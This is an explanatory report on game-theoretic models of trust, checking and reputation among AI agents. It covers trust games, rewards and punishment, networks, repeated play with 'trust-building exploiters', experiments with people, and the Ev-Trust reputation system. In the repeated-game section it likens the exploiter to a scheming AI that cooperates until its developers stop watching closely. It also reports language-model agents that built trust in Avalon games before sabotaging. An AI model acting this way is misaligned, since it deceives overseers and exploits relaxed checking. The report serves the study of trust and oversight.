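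Some trustworthy suppliers survive. Once the trusters have gone, every supplier earns zero and nobody has a reason to copy anyone else, so the mixture stops changing. With an R1 of 6, less than a sixth of the remaining suppliers are trustworthy. Lower values of R1 and R2 leave more trustworthy suppliers, because the trusters disappear sooner and untrustworthy suppliers have less time to spread. Starting with fewer untrustworthy suppliers only delays the outcome, and the point at 5/11 and 6/11 holds only if there are none.

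### Fixed roles and the option to decline

In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Lim and Masuda (2023) object to two assumptions in this model. The first is that trusters have to trust, so the model cannot show whether an agent would choose to. The second is that trusters can become suppliers by copying them, so the game ends when no trusters are left. Abbass and colleagues illustrated their game with citizens and governors, and Lim and Masuda point out that a society of only governors is unrealistic.

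The objection about roles is weaker for software, since an operator can replace an agent that relies on others' outputs with one that supplies them. The objection about forced trust is more serious, because a coding agent can always refuse a patch.

In Lim and Masuda's own model, relying agents and suppliers form separate populations, and each agent copies only members of its own population. Relying agents can decline to trust. From time to time, a fixed number of each are drawn at random to play once, with payoffs that follow the general version of the game with *r*. Relying agents no longer die out, but they all end up declining. Suppliers cheat more and more while anyone trusts them, until the honest share falls below 1/(1 + *r*) and relying agents do better by declining. The original model's conclusion that trust dies out therefore holds, even though its trusters disappeared for a questionable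 reason.

Lim and Masuda also vary how investments add up. For example, when several agents jointly fund a tool, each further contribution might add more or less than the one before. Such effects are enough to sustain cooperation in some other group games, but not in this one. They change how much a supplier receives, but a cheating supplier always keeps 1/*r* times as much as an honest one, so its incentive to cheat is the same.

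In *To Be a Truster or Not to Be* (Lim and Masuda, 2024), every agent is both a buyer and a seller, like a company that buys from some firms and sells to others, and agents copy whoever does best across both roles. Trust still fails in a large population whose members meet at random, whatever the shape of the curve. Agents that cheat always do better as sellers, and once honest sellers are too rare, agents that trust do worse as buyers.

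### Paying suppliers to be honest

In Lim and Masuda's model with fixed roles, an institution can change this result by charging every supplier a fee and rewarding the honest ones. Suppose five relying agents meet five suppliers, *r* is 0.6 and investments simply add up. If everyone trusts, a supplier earns 1 by cheating and 0.6 by working honestly. A reward above 0.4 therefore makes honesty the better choice, and the population reaches full trust and full honesty from any starting mixture that contains some of each strategy. The relying agents need no reward, because they gain by trusting once suppliers are honest.

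The reward has to grow with the amount at stake, because a cheating supplier then has more to take. A reward of about 0.22 is enough if each further investment adds 30% less than the one before, but it has to be about 0.72 if each adds 30% more.

With half the necessary reward and investments that simply add up, trust and honesty rise and fall in a cycle, with an average of half of the relying agents trusting and 62.5% of suppliers being honest. Raising the reward further increases average trust but leaves average honesty at 62.5% until the reward reaches 0.4. As in the inspection game, one side's payoffs determine how the other side behaves. The cycle settles into a steady mixture if each further investment adds less than the last, but if each adds more, the swings grow until the population moves between extremes.

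Rewarding relying agents for trusting is worse. If that reward is larger than what they lose when a supplier cheats, and the reward for suppliers is too small, every relying agent trusts and every supplier cheats. An operator that judged its agents by how many outputs they accepted would create much the same incentive.

Incentives also have to be worth their overhead. If the institution collects $1.50 for every $1 it pays out, and further investments add no more than earlier ones, full trust raises the average payoff across relying agents and suppliers only if *r* is above 0.2. Below that, the average is higher with no institution and no trust.

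Relying agents can also offer the rewards themselves. In simulations where agents deal only with their neighbours, *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (2026) finds that moderate rewards stop mistrust from dominating. Very large rewards end up favouring suppliers that return nothing, and trust collapses again.

### When agents deal only with neighbours

In all the populations described so far that lost trust, any agent can meet any other. If agents instead deal with and copy only a few fixed neighbours, honest agents can form clusters that cheats have trouble entering.

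In *Effects of update rules on networked N-player trust game dynamics*, Chica, Chiong and colleagues (2017) simulated the game with three strategies on a grid of 1,024 players. They kept R1 at 6 and set R2 to about 6.7, 8 or 10. In one set of runs, 30% of players began as trusters, 25% as trustworthy suppliers and 45% as untrustworthy suppliers. When each player copied its best-earning neighbour, the untrustworthy suppliers disappeared, even with R2 at 10.

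The result depended on how players copied their neighbours. If they could copy any neighbour, including worse-earning ones, but were more likely to copy those with higher earnings, untrustworthy suppliers took over the grid when R2 was 10. If they copied only better-earning neighbours, and did so more often when the difference was large, untrustworthy suppliers took over part of the grid. On a network where a few players had many connections and most had few, no copying rule sustained trust when R2 was 10.

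*Evolution of trust in structured populations* (Wang, 2023) reaches a less hopeful result through mathematical analysis. It studies a two-player version on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and earnings have only a slight influence on copying. Trusters still die out as soon as any untrustworthy suppliers enter. The network affects only how many trustworthy suppliers can remain afterwards. With four neighbours each, an R1 of 1.8 and an R2 of 2, trustworthy suppliers can make up as much as 89% of the final population under one copying rule, compared with 56% when players mix freely, but no trusters are left to benefit from them.

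Wang argues that clusters bring similar players together, which helps in games where similar players benefit each other. In this game, a truster surrounded by other trusters earns nothing because it needs a supplier. Wang's results probably differ from those of Chica and colleagues because of how strongly earnings drive copying. Players quickly abandon a neighbourhood full of cheats if they always copy the best earner nearby, but not if earnings barely affect whom they copy.

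Clusters should therefore help more when each agent is both buyer and seller, since two similar agents can then trade with each other. Lim and Masuda's 2024 simulations support this. On a grid of 1,024 agents with four neighbours each, agents that both trust and honour trust can take hold if *r* is high enough. The range of *r* that allows this is wider when each further investment adds more than the one before. On networks with hubs, however, such increasing returns make trust harder to establish.

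Lim and Masuda tested intervening at the hubs. When they started the best-connected quarter of agents as both trusting and honest, that strategy ended up considerably more common. Starting the hubs as honest suppliers that trusted no one worked about as well. Both interventions happen only once, at the start. The main results also held when agents switched strategy at random 1% of the time, which steadily introduced a few new cheats.

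*The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020) reports more pessimistic results for networks in general. It finds that trust never evolves on grids, on random networks or in freely mixing populations. Trust does evolve on networks with hubs, but only when an agent's success depends on its total earnings rather than its average per contact. Trustworthiness evolves there too, but only for some payoffs. Whether a network sustains trust therefore depends on details that an agent seldom knows about its own surroundings.

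### Punishment by the trusters

Trusters can also try to deter untrustworthy suppliers by punishing them. Punishing lowers a truster's own payoff, so each would rather leave it to someone else. *Evolution of trust in a hierarchical population with punishing investors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets punishers also fine trusters who do not punish. Players have fixed roles, copy only others in the same role, and meet in random groups. Each punisher spends a set budget on fining the untrustworthy suppliers in its group, if there are any, and the same amount on fining the trusters who do not punish.

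Punishment can make suppliers honest only if the budget exceeds a threshold. For groups of ten in a population with 10% trusters, and with R1 = 6 and R2 = 8 as before, Sun and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about a quarter of the unit that each truster hands over. With a smaller budget, a supplier gains more by cheating than it can expect to lose in fines, and all suppliers end up cheating.

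Above the threshold, the population can settle into a state in which every truster is a punisher and every supplier is honest. Being a punisher then costs nothing, because there is nobody to fine. Each punisher splits its budget among the cheats in its group, so if only one supplier cheated, every punisher in the group would spend its whole budget on fining that supplier.

But the population can also settle into a state in which nobody punishes and every supplier cheats. This state is stable however large the budget is, because a lone punisher would spend heavily and change little. The starting numbers of punishers and honest suppliers determine which of the two states emerges. Larger budgets let more starting mixtures reach the honest state, until further increases make no difference.

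Trusters in this model cannot decline, so the model shares one of the weaknesses that Lim and Masuda criticised. It shows that punishment can keep suppliers honest when trusters must keep dealing with them, but not whether trusters who could leave would stay and give up some of their own payoff to punish.

### What an open population of AI agents is like

None of these models uses data from AI agents, so anyone applying them has to judge which assumptions fit. In an open population, such as a marketplace where any operator can register an agent and offer work to strangers, new identities cost almost nothing, operators can copy a successful configuration in minutes, and most agents rarely meet the same partner twice.

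A marketplace of AI agents looks more like the freely mixing populations, where trust fails, than like the grids, where it can survive. The grid results depend on agents dealing with the same few neighbours and copying only them. An operator that can see which agents earn the most anywhere in the marketplace has no reason to copy only its neighbours. Faster copying doesn't change the final outcome of the replicator dynamics, but it shortens the time before trust collapses. Agents that work together for long periods, for example inside one company, are more like those on the grid. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives suppliers a separate reason to behave well.

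If new identities are easy to create, untrustworthy suppliers keep entering, so the population can never settle at the point with 5/11 trusters and 6/11 trustworthy suppliers. Punishment also becomes less effective, because a supplier that expects a fine can abandon its identity and return under another. For the same reason, a record of past conduct protects a relying agent only if a supplier with a bad record can't easily start afresh.

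Lim and Masuda's reward scheme suits an open population better than fines do. Every supplier pays the fee in advance and gets a reward only for honest work. A supplier that cheats and disappears loses the reward and has to pay the fee again under its next identity. A marketplace could run this scheme without fixed neighbours or lasting identities.

However, the marketplace can only tell which suppliers were honest if someone checks their work. The marketplace could check a random sample and raise the rewards in proportion, as in the audit scheme described earlier. With *r* at 0.6 and one output in ten checked, each reward would have to exceed 4 instead of 0.4. The relying agents could then use outputs without checking them, but only because the marketplace was checking some of them.

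## Repeated dealings, and checking less as a record builds up

A supplier that expects to deal with the same agent again has something to lose by cheating. Suppose the stranger from the first example sends the coding agent a patch every week. If one is bad, the coding agent can refuse the next, so the supplier has to weigh what it saves on one patch against all its later business. This deters cheating only if the coding agent notices bad patches, and testing every patch uses resources every week. A long run of good patches is a reason to test less often, but a dishonest supplier could anticipate this and wait to send a bad patch until it might go untested.

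Han, Perret and Powers built an evolutionary model of this problem in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2021). Perret, Han and colleagues extended it in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2026) to cover milder conflicts of interest and agents that make mistakes.

### Five strategies

Two agents meet for many rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each is both a supplier and a relying agent, as when two coding agents exchange patches. In the main version, cooperating means doing careful work that takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 2 to the partner. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 (the temptation, *T*) and the other gets −1 (the sucker's payoff, *S*). This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma* because in a single round each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both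 prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

An agent learns what its partner did only if it pays *c* for a check. There are five strategies:

- *Always cooperate* never checks.
- *Always defect* never checks either.
- *Tit-for-Tat*, as before, copies the partner's previous move and checks every round.
- *Trust-based cooperation* plays Tit-for-Tat until the partner has cooperated θ more times than it has defected. After that it keeps cooperating and checks each round with probability *m*. If a check finds a defection, it returns to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the game.
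- The *trust-building exploiter* cooperates and checks until it reaches the same threshold θ, then defects for the rest of the game.

A truster in this model is a player who plays trust-based cooperation. This report uses *m* for the checking rate, *c* for the checking cost and *n* for the number of rounds. The papers use *p*, ε and *r* for these, but *r* had another meaning in the trust game, so the number of rounds is *n* here.

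The exploiter knows exactly when a truster starts checking less, because both use the same threshold θ. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trust. A real supplier would have to find out its customer's threshold, so a relying agent has good reason to keep its own threshold secret.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to a scheming AI system, which appears to share its developers' goals until they stop watching it closely. Language-model agents used a similar strategy in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), where they played Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties. Agents on the evil side built trust in early missions before sabotaging later ones in 75% of games at higher reasoning settings, compared with 36% at low ones.

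### What each strategy earns

The average payoffs per round in the most important pairings are:

- Tit-for-Tat facing Tit-for-Tat: 1 − *c*
- truster facing truster: 1 − *c*[θ + *m*(*n* − θ)]/*n*
- exploiter facing truster: [θ(1 − *c*) + *TE*]/*n*
- truster facing exploiter: [θ(1 − *c*) + *SE* − *c*(*n* − θ − *E*)]/*n*

Here *E* = [1 − (1 − *m*)^(*n* − θ)]/*m* is the average number of rounds in which the exploiter cheats successfully. In the first θ rounds both players cooperate and check, so each gets 1 − *c* per round. The exploiter then gets *T* per round and the truster gets *S*, up to and including the round in which the truster checks. After that both defect. The exploiter gets nothing, and the truster loses *c* per round because Tit-for-Tat checks every round.

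Han and colleagues mostly use 50 rounds, a θ of 3, a checking cost of 0.25 and an *m* of 0.25. With these values, two Tit-for-Tat players each earn 0.75 per round. Two trusters each check in the first three rounds and in about 12 of the other 47, so each earns 0.93 per round. An exploiter facing a truster earns 2.25 while it builds trust, 8 from an average of four rounds of cheating, and nothing in the remaining 43 rounds, for a total of 10.25, or 0.21 per round.

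The table gives the payoff to the strategy in each row when it meets the strategy in each column.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-Tat | Truster | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Always defect | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| Truster | 0.93 | −0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
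| Exploiter | 1.93 | −0.27 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

A population of trusters is vulnerable even without exploiters. An agent that always cooperates earns 1 among trusters, slightly more than the trusters do, because it never checks. Such agents can therefore spread, and once they are common, an agent that always defects earns close to 2. Users in Bashir and colleagues' model had the same incentive to leave checking to others.

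A truster that meets an exploiter loses more after it discovers the cheating than before. The four rounds of cheating subtract 4 in total, while checking the exploiter for another 43 rounds subtracts almost 11. A coding agent could stop dealing with the supplier, and if the truster did that, its average would be about −0.04 per round instead of −0.25.

### How rarely a truster can check

Checking less often saves trusters very little but helps exploiters a great deal.

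| Checking rate *m* | Rounds of successful cheating | Truster facing truster | Exploiter facing truster | Truster facing exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.93 | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 9.9 | 0.96 | 0.44 | −0.34 |
| 0.04 | 21.3 | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.51 |
| 0.02 | 30.7 | 0.98 | 1.27 | −0.65 |

When two agents interact for 50 rounds and *m* falls below roughly 0.035, or about one check in 29 rounds, a single exploiter earns more than the trusters around it, and others start to copy it. With 100 rounds, the threshold falls to about 0.017. In both cases trusters need to average about 1.6 checks after trust is established, so they can check less often in longer relationships.

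Staying just above the limit is risky because it protects only against the first few exploiters. In a population of only trusters and exploiters, exploiters do better once they make up more than about 12% of the population if *m* is 0.04, or more than about 71% if *m* is 0.25.

### When trust spreads

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 agents that copy each other. An agent's success only slightly raises the chance that others copy it. An agent that earns 1 less per round than another copies it with a probability of 52.5%, compared with 50% if they earned the same. Chance therefore matters a lot, and trusters need some luck to spread at first. In a population that otherwise always defects, trusters earn more than defectors only once they make up about 23% of it. Tit-for-Tat players would need to make up about 28%.

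Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy at checking costs from 0 to about 0.3. At a checking cost of zero, the population spent most of its time playing either trust-based cooperation or Tit-for-Tat. As the checking cost rose, Tit-for-Tat declined quickly, and at high costs most of the population always defected. Adding trusters and exploiters to the other three strategies still increased cooperation when the checking cost was about the same as the cost of the careful work.

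An intermediate checking rate worked best, except when checks used no resources. Trusters that checked often used too many resources. Those that checked rarely lost out to Tit-for-Tat when checks used few resources, to exploiters when checks used a moderate amount, and to agents that always defect when checks used a lot. When checks used few resources and trusters rarely made them, the option of trusting reduced overall cooperation because these trusters let exploiters spread in a population that Tit-for-Tat would have protected.

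Han and colleagues also multiplied the game's payoffs while keeping the checking cost fixed. With 20 rounds, most agents defected when the stakes were a tenth of the usual size, because the checking cost was too large relative to the payoffs it protected. Trusters did best at moderate stakes. At a thousand times the usual stakes, exploiters dominated because even brief cheating brought a huge gain. If relationships were long enough, however, trusters remained the most common strategy at high stakes.

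The failure at high stakes probably has more to do with how the model's trusters behave than with trust in general. They wait three rounds and then check a quarter of the time, whether they are exchanging small bug fixes or access to a bank account. A sensible agent would check more often as the stakes rose. The other patterns held when Han and colleagues raised θ to 5 or 10. They also held when agents copied successful agents more strongly, although trust then evolved only if checking took little effort.

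### Milder conflicts of interest

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gains in the short run by cheating a cooperative partner. Perret and colleagues also study two games in which the conflict is weaker.

In the *Snowdrift* game, an agent prefers that its partner do the work but would do it alone if necessary, as when two agents both need a broken shared tool fixed. In the *Stag Hunt*, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too, but cooperating alone brings a loss, as when two agents consider moving to a new data format that is useful only if both switch. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 1 and mutual defection 0. In Perret and colleagues' examples, *T* is 1.25 and *S* is 0.25 in the Snowdrift game, while *T* is 0.1 and *S* is −1 in the Stag Hunt.

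Trusters were common in all three games, but they increased cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. They increased it in the Prisoner's Dilemma at every checking cost tested, had little effect in the Snowdrift game, and didn't increase it in the Stag Hunt when agents made no mistakes. Strategies that respond to their partner's behaviour help cooperation get started in the Stag Hunt, but agents that always cooperate and never check can then take over. Perret and colleagues therefore expect lowering the checking cost to help less in such games than in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

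Lowering *m* from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoff formulas suggest why. With 50 rounds and an *m* of 0.04, an exploiter in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 0.90, close to the 0.98 that trusters earn with each other. In the Snowdrift game, an exploiter earns only 0.58, and exploitation beats mutual trust only if *m* is below about 0.01. In the Stag Hunt, exploitation never beats mutual trust, because cheating a cooperator brings 0.1 instead of 1, so frequent checks mostly guard against cheating that benefits nobody.

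An agent should therefore consider what its supplier would gain from a bad output before deciding how much to check. Two agents that one company has assigned to the same project may be playing something like a Stag Hunt. Dealing with an outside supplier that is paid per patch and saves money by skipping tests is closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the coding agent should keep checking that supplier's patches more often.

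### Why it can help to miss some mistakes

Perret and colleagues also let agents make the wrong move by accident. More mistakes meant fewer trusters and more agents that always defect, but trusters were still common when 5% of moves were mistakes. Trust increased cooperation at error rates up to 10%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the increase was largest at 2–3%, and in the Stag Hunt trust helped only when agents made mistakes.

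Tit-for-Tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating until another mistake interrupts them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this halves their average payoff from 1 to 0.5, before any deduction for checking.

A truster misses most of its partner's mistakes because it checks only some rounds. If the partner makes a mistake in 2% of rounds, a Tit-for-Tat player, which checks every round, has a 36% chance of seeing none in 50 rounds. A truster that checks a quarter of the time has a 74% chance.

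The mistakes that a truster misses still do harm. Missing them is better only because the alternative is a long exchange of retaliation, and a coding agent that finds a bug can return the patch without writing a bad one in response. Tit-for-Tat is also a weak strategy to compare trust against. Han and colleagues mention more forgiving versions that their model leaves out, and one of those might avoid retaliation while still checking every round. The checks would lower its payoff, so trust could keep an advantage, but probably a smaller one. Trusters aren't especially forgiving either, since a single mistake that they notice ends their trust for the rest of the game.

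### People who have to pay for checks

An experiment with people found a similar pattern of checking. In *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), 152 students played a trust game for 12 rounds, always with the same partner. In each round, the first player chose whether to trust the second. If the first player declined, both got 15 tokens. If the first player trusted and the second honoured that trust, the first got 30 and the second 25. If the second did not honour it, the first got 5 and the second 50. One group saw their partner's choice automatically, another could look for free, and a third had to pay 5 tokens to look. The second player never knew whether the first had looked.

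The fee didn't make first players less willing to go ahead. They did so in 64% of rounds when they saw everything, 69% when looking was free and 71% when they had to pay, and these differences could easily have been due to chance. But the fee greatly reduced checking. Players who could look for free did so every time, while those who had to pay looked in only 47% of the rounds in which they went ahead. Most of them checked at the start and cut back later, but only if their partner had behaved well early on. After the fifth round, most of those who went ahead did so without looking.

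Some partners took advantage of the reduced checking. In the group that paid for checks, first players received 47% of the pair's combined earnings in the first six rounds and 39% in the last six. In the other two groups, their share in the last six rounds was about 45%. The players knew when the game would end, which itself encourages late cheating, but the larger drop suggests that less checking added to it. Total earnings were about the same in all three groups, even after subtracting the fees, so reduced checking moved money from first players to their partners.

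Goeschl and Jarke suspect that some people behave well early on to escape checks later. A good record is worth more to a dishonest agent if checks then become rare, because the agent can cheat several times before anyone notices, whereas it can usually cheat only once when every move is visible.

Later experiments on language-model agents, including Chen's, measure whether they also check less as a record builds up.

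### If agents could choose how much to check

In the evolutionary model, θ and *m* are fixed. Perret and colleagues suggest that if both could evolve, exploiters could push them upwards, since more careful trusters would do better. But with the usual payoffs, if fewer than about one partner in 70 is an exploiter and the rest cooperate, a truster earns most by never checking again once trust is established. Each truster therefore gains by checking less often than is needed to keep exploiters away. If *m* could evolve, trusters would probably check less and less until exploiters returned, much as cheating and inspection alternate in the inspection game.

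Trust also never recovers in the model. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) let it recover and let the relying agent decide when to check. The supplier's effort affects a quality level that persists for some time, and the relying agent learns the current level only by inspecting. In equilibrium, the relying agent stops inspecting for a period after every inspection. After a good result, the supplier initially makes no effort, trust gradually declines, and the relying agent then starts to inspect at random times. After a bad result, the relationship can end for good, or the supplier can work as hard as possible until the relying agent inspects again at a predictable time.

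Making inspections easier can make this relationship worse. If the relying agent inspects too readily, the relationship becomes less valuable to the supplier, which then has less reason to work to preserve it. In the single-round inspection game, by contrast, easier checks reduced cheating. The harmful effect depends on quality persisting over time and on the relying agent being unable to commit to an inspection schedule in advance, so it fits a continuing service better than a series of separate patches.

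Deterring cheating may not require permanent distrust. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a game in which one player may deceive another, who can pay to inspect. The second player inspects less often as the first builds a record of honesty. A temporary punishment after a detected deception can support the same inspection and deception thresholds as ending the relationship. After a bad patch, a coding agent could therefore test every patch from that supplier for a while, then gradually test fewer. This would also keep one honest mistake from ruining a long relationship.

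An exploiter could take advantage of a second chance, but Perret and colleagues point out that it would first have to cooperate for long enough to rebuild trust, which limits what it can gain. Requiring a longer good record the second time would limit the gain further.

### Short relationships and new partners

All of this depends on relationships lasting. With the usual payoffs and an *m* of 0.25, exploitation beats mutual trust if the relationship lasts ten rounds or fewer, because too few rounds remain after the truster discovers the cheating. If it lasts no more than three rounds, a truster never reduces its checking and loses as much to it as a Tit-for-Tat player does. With only one round, the result is the same as in the single deals described earlier.

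The model also keeps partners together after one has cheated. The exploiter earns only 0.21 because it spends an average of 43 rounds with a truster that no longer cooperates. If it could leave as soon as the truster caught it and start again with another truster under a new name, it would earn 10.25 every seven rounds on average. That is about 1.46 per round, well above the 0.93 that trusters earn together. An agent that always defects would do even better by changing partners every round. It would earn 2 each time, because trusters and Tit-for-Tat players both cooperate in the first round.

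The population is also fully mixed. Perret and colleagues note that dealing mainly with neighbours can help cooperation in repeated games too, and this would make it harder for a cheat to keep finding new partners.

A check protects only later rounds, as in Bashir and colleagues' model. A coding agent that tests patches before merging them can learn about a supplier in the first few rounds at much less risk. If it can test only after use, or not at all, it needs information from agents that have dealt with the supplier before.

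## Choosing suppliers by reputation

A supplier that never meets the same agent twice can still lose business by cheating if other agents hear about it. If the coding agent has never dealt with the supplier of a patch, it may be able to look up how that supplier's earlier patches turned out for others. Unlike a record of the agent's own dealings, this information is available before the first deal. But someone has to collect it, agents have to use it, and the supplier may be able to fake it.

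### When a record makes honesty pay

In the dollar version of the trust game, a supplier gets $15 for honest work, $25 for cheating and $5 if the relying agent declines. Let *q* be the probability that the relying agent knows the supplier's record. Suppose that agents who know the record decline only cheats, and that all other agents go ahead. An honest supplier then gets $15 every time, while a cheat gets an average of 25 − 20*q* dollars, so honest suppliers earn more than cheats when *q* is above one half.

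The threshold is lower if uninformed agents are cautious. If only half of them go ahead, a cheat finds fewer victims, so honesty pays once *q* is above one third. Mistakes in the records raise the threshold. If agents wrongly turn away an honest supplier 10% of the time, that supplier averages $14, and *q* has to exceed 55% for honesty to pay.

*Information, irrationality, and the evolution of trust* (Manapat, Nowak and Rand, 2013) studies this effect in an evolutionary model of a trust game. In the game, an investor can give money to a trustee, and trustees compete for investors. Investors sometimes know in advance what fraction a trustee returns.

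If investors know often enough what fraction a trustee returns, the whole population becomes trusting and trustworthy, according to ProSocial World's *The Evolution of Trust* (2013), a summary by one of the researchers. This holds even in deals where the investor knows nothing about the trustee, because each trustee returns the same fraction to everyone, so the informed investors protect the uninformed ones. But a supplier that could see which agents had looked it up could treat those agents fairly and cheat the rest.

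With less information, trust and trustworthiness rise and fall in a cycle. Trustees first become trustworthy, and investors start to trust them. Trustees then begin to exploit that trust, and investors withdraw it.

The investors in this model learn what a trustee will do. A real record shows only what a supplier has done, so it gives no warning of a trust-building exploiter that has not yet cheated anyone.

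### How many agents need to care about ratings

*Coevolution of trustful buyers and cooperative sellers in the trust game* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2011) models an online marketplace in which buyers and sellers almost never meet twice. Every buyer can see each seller's reputation, which is good or bad depending on the latest rating. Some buyers rate sellers truthfully, while others always give a good rating. Some buyers avoid sellers with a bad reputation, while others prefer them, buy from anyone or buy from no one.

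Masuda and Nakamura find that reputation can sustain honest trade under fairly lenient conditions, even if many buyers ignore it and only a modest share of buyers rate sellers truthfully. Under the same conditions, a market in which nobody buys and every seller cheats can also be stable, so the outcome can depend on how buyers and sellers behave at the start.

Their payoff formulas show how careless ratings and careless buying interact. The dollar payoffs above correspond to *r* = 0.5 in the general version of the trust game. Suppose ratings contain no accidental errors and buyers who ignore reputation buy from everyone.

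| Gain from an honest deal, *r* | Buyers who rate truthfully | Share of buyers who must avoid bad sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | more than 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | more than 67% |
| 0.8 | 100% | more than 20% |
| 0.8 | 50% | more than 33% |

Careless ratings do harm because a single undeserved good rating restores a cheat's reputation. A marketplace could reduce this harm by showing a longer history of ratings instead of only the latest one.

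### Why agents stop looking at records

Looking up a record takes time and computing power, and there may be a fee. If a lookup costs the relying agent $0.25 and a cheat would cost it $5, the lookup is worthwhile only if more than 5% of suppliers cheat. When nearly all suppliers are honest, each agent does better by skipping it. But if fewer than half of agents look up records, cheating becomes profitable. In equilibrium, as in the inspection game, half of the agents look up records and 5% of suppliers cheat.

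In Masuda and Nakamura's model, ratings contain errors, so a buyer who avoids badly rated sellers occasionally turns away an honest one. When every seller is honest, buyers who ignore ratings therefore earn slightly more, even though the ratings are free.

Information about reputation can still help when agents have to pay for it. *An Evolutionary Game Model with Punishment and Protection to Promote Trust* notes that McNamara and colleagues showed trust and trustworthiness can increase when investors can buy information about trustees' past behaviour. New cheats also keep entering an open marketplace, so agents have a continuing reason to check suppliers' past behaviour.

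One advantage of records over checks is that many agents can use the same report. However, the agent that writes the report does the work and gets none of the benefit, so there may be too few reports. If agents stop checking well-rated suppliers, the reports will also contain less and less information about the quality of the work.

### How Ev-Trust scores a supplier

*Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reputation system for language-model agents that buy and sell services without a central authority. A supplier can do high-quality work, do low-effort, poor work, commit fraud or refuse the job. Fraud takes almost no effort but risks a penalty. The buying agent picks the supplier it trusts most and offers to pay more if its trust in that supplier exceeds a threshold.

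Trust here means an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely a supplier is to behave well. It does not mean skipping a check. An agent combines *direct trust*, based on its own dealings with the supplier, with *indirect trust*, based on information from other agents.

Direct trust depends on two measurements of each response, after a program has turned the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning:

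- The *match*, *a*, measures how similar the response is in meaning to the request. It drops to zero if the response breaks an explicit requirement, such as a format or a numerical limit.
- The *drift*, *v*, measures how far the response is from the average of the supplier's earlier responses. A sudden jump may mean that the supplier has changed its behaviour.

Wang and colleagues assume that a trustworthy supplier produces the observed match with probability 1 − e^(−*ka*) and the observed drift with probability e^(−λ*v*). For an untrustworthy supplier, the probabilities are e^(−*ka*) and 1 − e^(−λ*v*). The constants *k* and λ control how strongly each measurement counts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives

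new odds = old odds × (e^(*ka*) − 1)/(e^(λ*v*) − 1),

where the odds are the current trust divided by one minus that trust. Trust therefore rises whenever *ka* is larger than λ*v*.

Suppose *k* is 2, λ is 1 and trust starts at 0.5. A response with a match of 0.8 and a drift of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 11.3. Trust rises to 0.92 after one response, 0.99 after two and 0.999 after three. If *k* is 1 and the drift is 0.6, trust rises more slowly, to 0.60 after one response, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten.

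Fast learning can also make trust slow to fall. Suppose the supplier that reached 0.999 after three responses then sends poor ones, each with a match of 0.2 and a drift of 1. Its trust is still 0.998 after the first poor response and drops below one half only after the sixth. In practice it could take longer, because the supplier's average would shift toward its poor responses and the measured drift would shrink.

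If a response breaks an explicit requirement, its match is zero, so the formula immediately reduces trust to zero. No later response could raise that trust unless recommendations from other agents contribute to the starting value for the next update.

To calculate indirect trust in a supplier, the agent multiplies its trust in each neighbour it trusts by that neighbour's trust in the supplier, then averages the results. This gives it some information about a supplier it has never dealt with.

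### How a good record becomes future income

Ev-Trust also assumes that suppliers consider what trust will earn them later. A supplier's expected income includes the term α × (probability of selection at its current trust) × (expected payment). The weight α is how much the supplier cares about future business.

Using replicator dynamics, Wang and colleagues show that a fully honest population can resist a few fraudulent suppliers if

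α > (*c*ₕ − δ)/(*r*ₕ × ΔΨ).

Here *c*ₕ is what high-quality work costs the supplier, δ is the expected penalty for fraud, *r*ₕ is the higher payment, and ΔΨ is how much more likely an agent is to select a trusted supplier than a distrusted one. In the paper's sample transactions, the payment is $15 and high-quality work costs $5. If the expected penalty is $1 and agents are 40 percentage points more likely to select a trusted supplier, α must exceed 0.67. If noisy scores reduce that difference to 10 points, α must exceed 2.67.

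This condition compares high-quality work only with fraud. A supplier can also save money by doing poor work, and the condition doesn't show that honest, high-quality work is more profitable than that.

### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues tested the system in a simulated market of 100 agents running on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents exchanged answers to questions that test everyday physical reasoning. Each agent began with a trust score of 0.5, and the market ran for 100 rounds. New agents equal to 10% of the population joined each round, and agents inactive for more than five rounds left.

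The researchers adapted three older systems to the same market and compared Ev-Trust with them. EigenTrust computes a score for each agent from everyone's ratings, giving more weight to highly rated raters. BRS estimates reliability from counts of good and bad outcomes. ICFP uses payments to encourage truthful feedback.

The share of services that were high quality rose from 79% to 98% under Ev-Trust and from 78% to 85% under EigenTrust. It barely changed under BRS, from 57% to 59%, and fell from 82% to 69% under ICFP. When many malicious agents joined at round 60, trust recovered only under Ev-Trust.

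The table gives the share of interactions that involved each type of malicious or random agent.

| Type of agent | Ev-Trust | EigenTrust | BRS | ICFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer that reverses its ratings | 3.1% | 30.4% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Buyer that rates at random | 10.4% | 16.2% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
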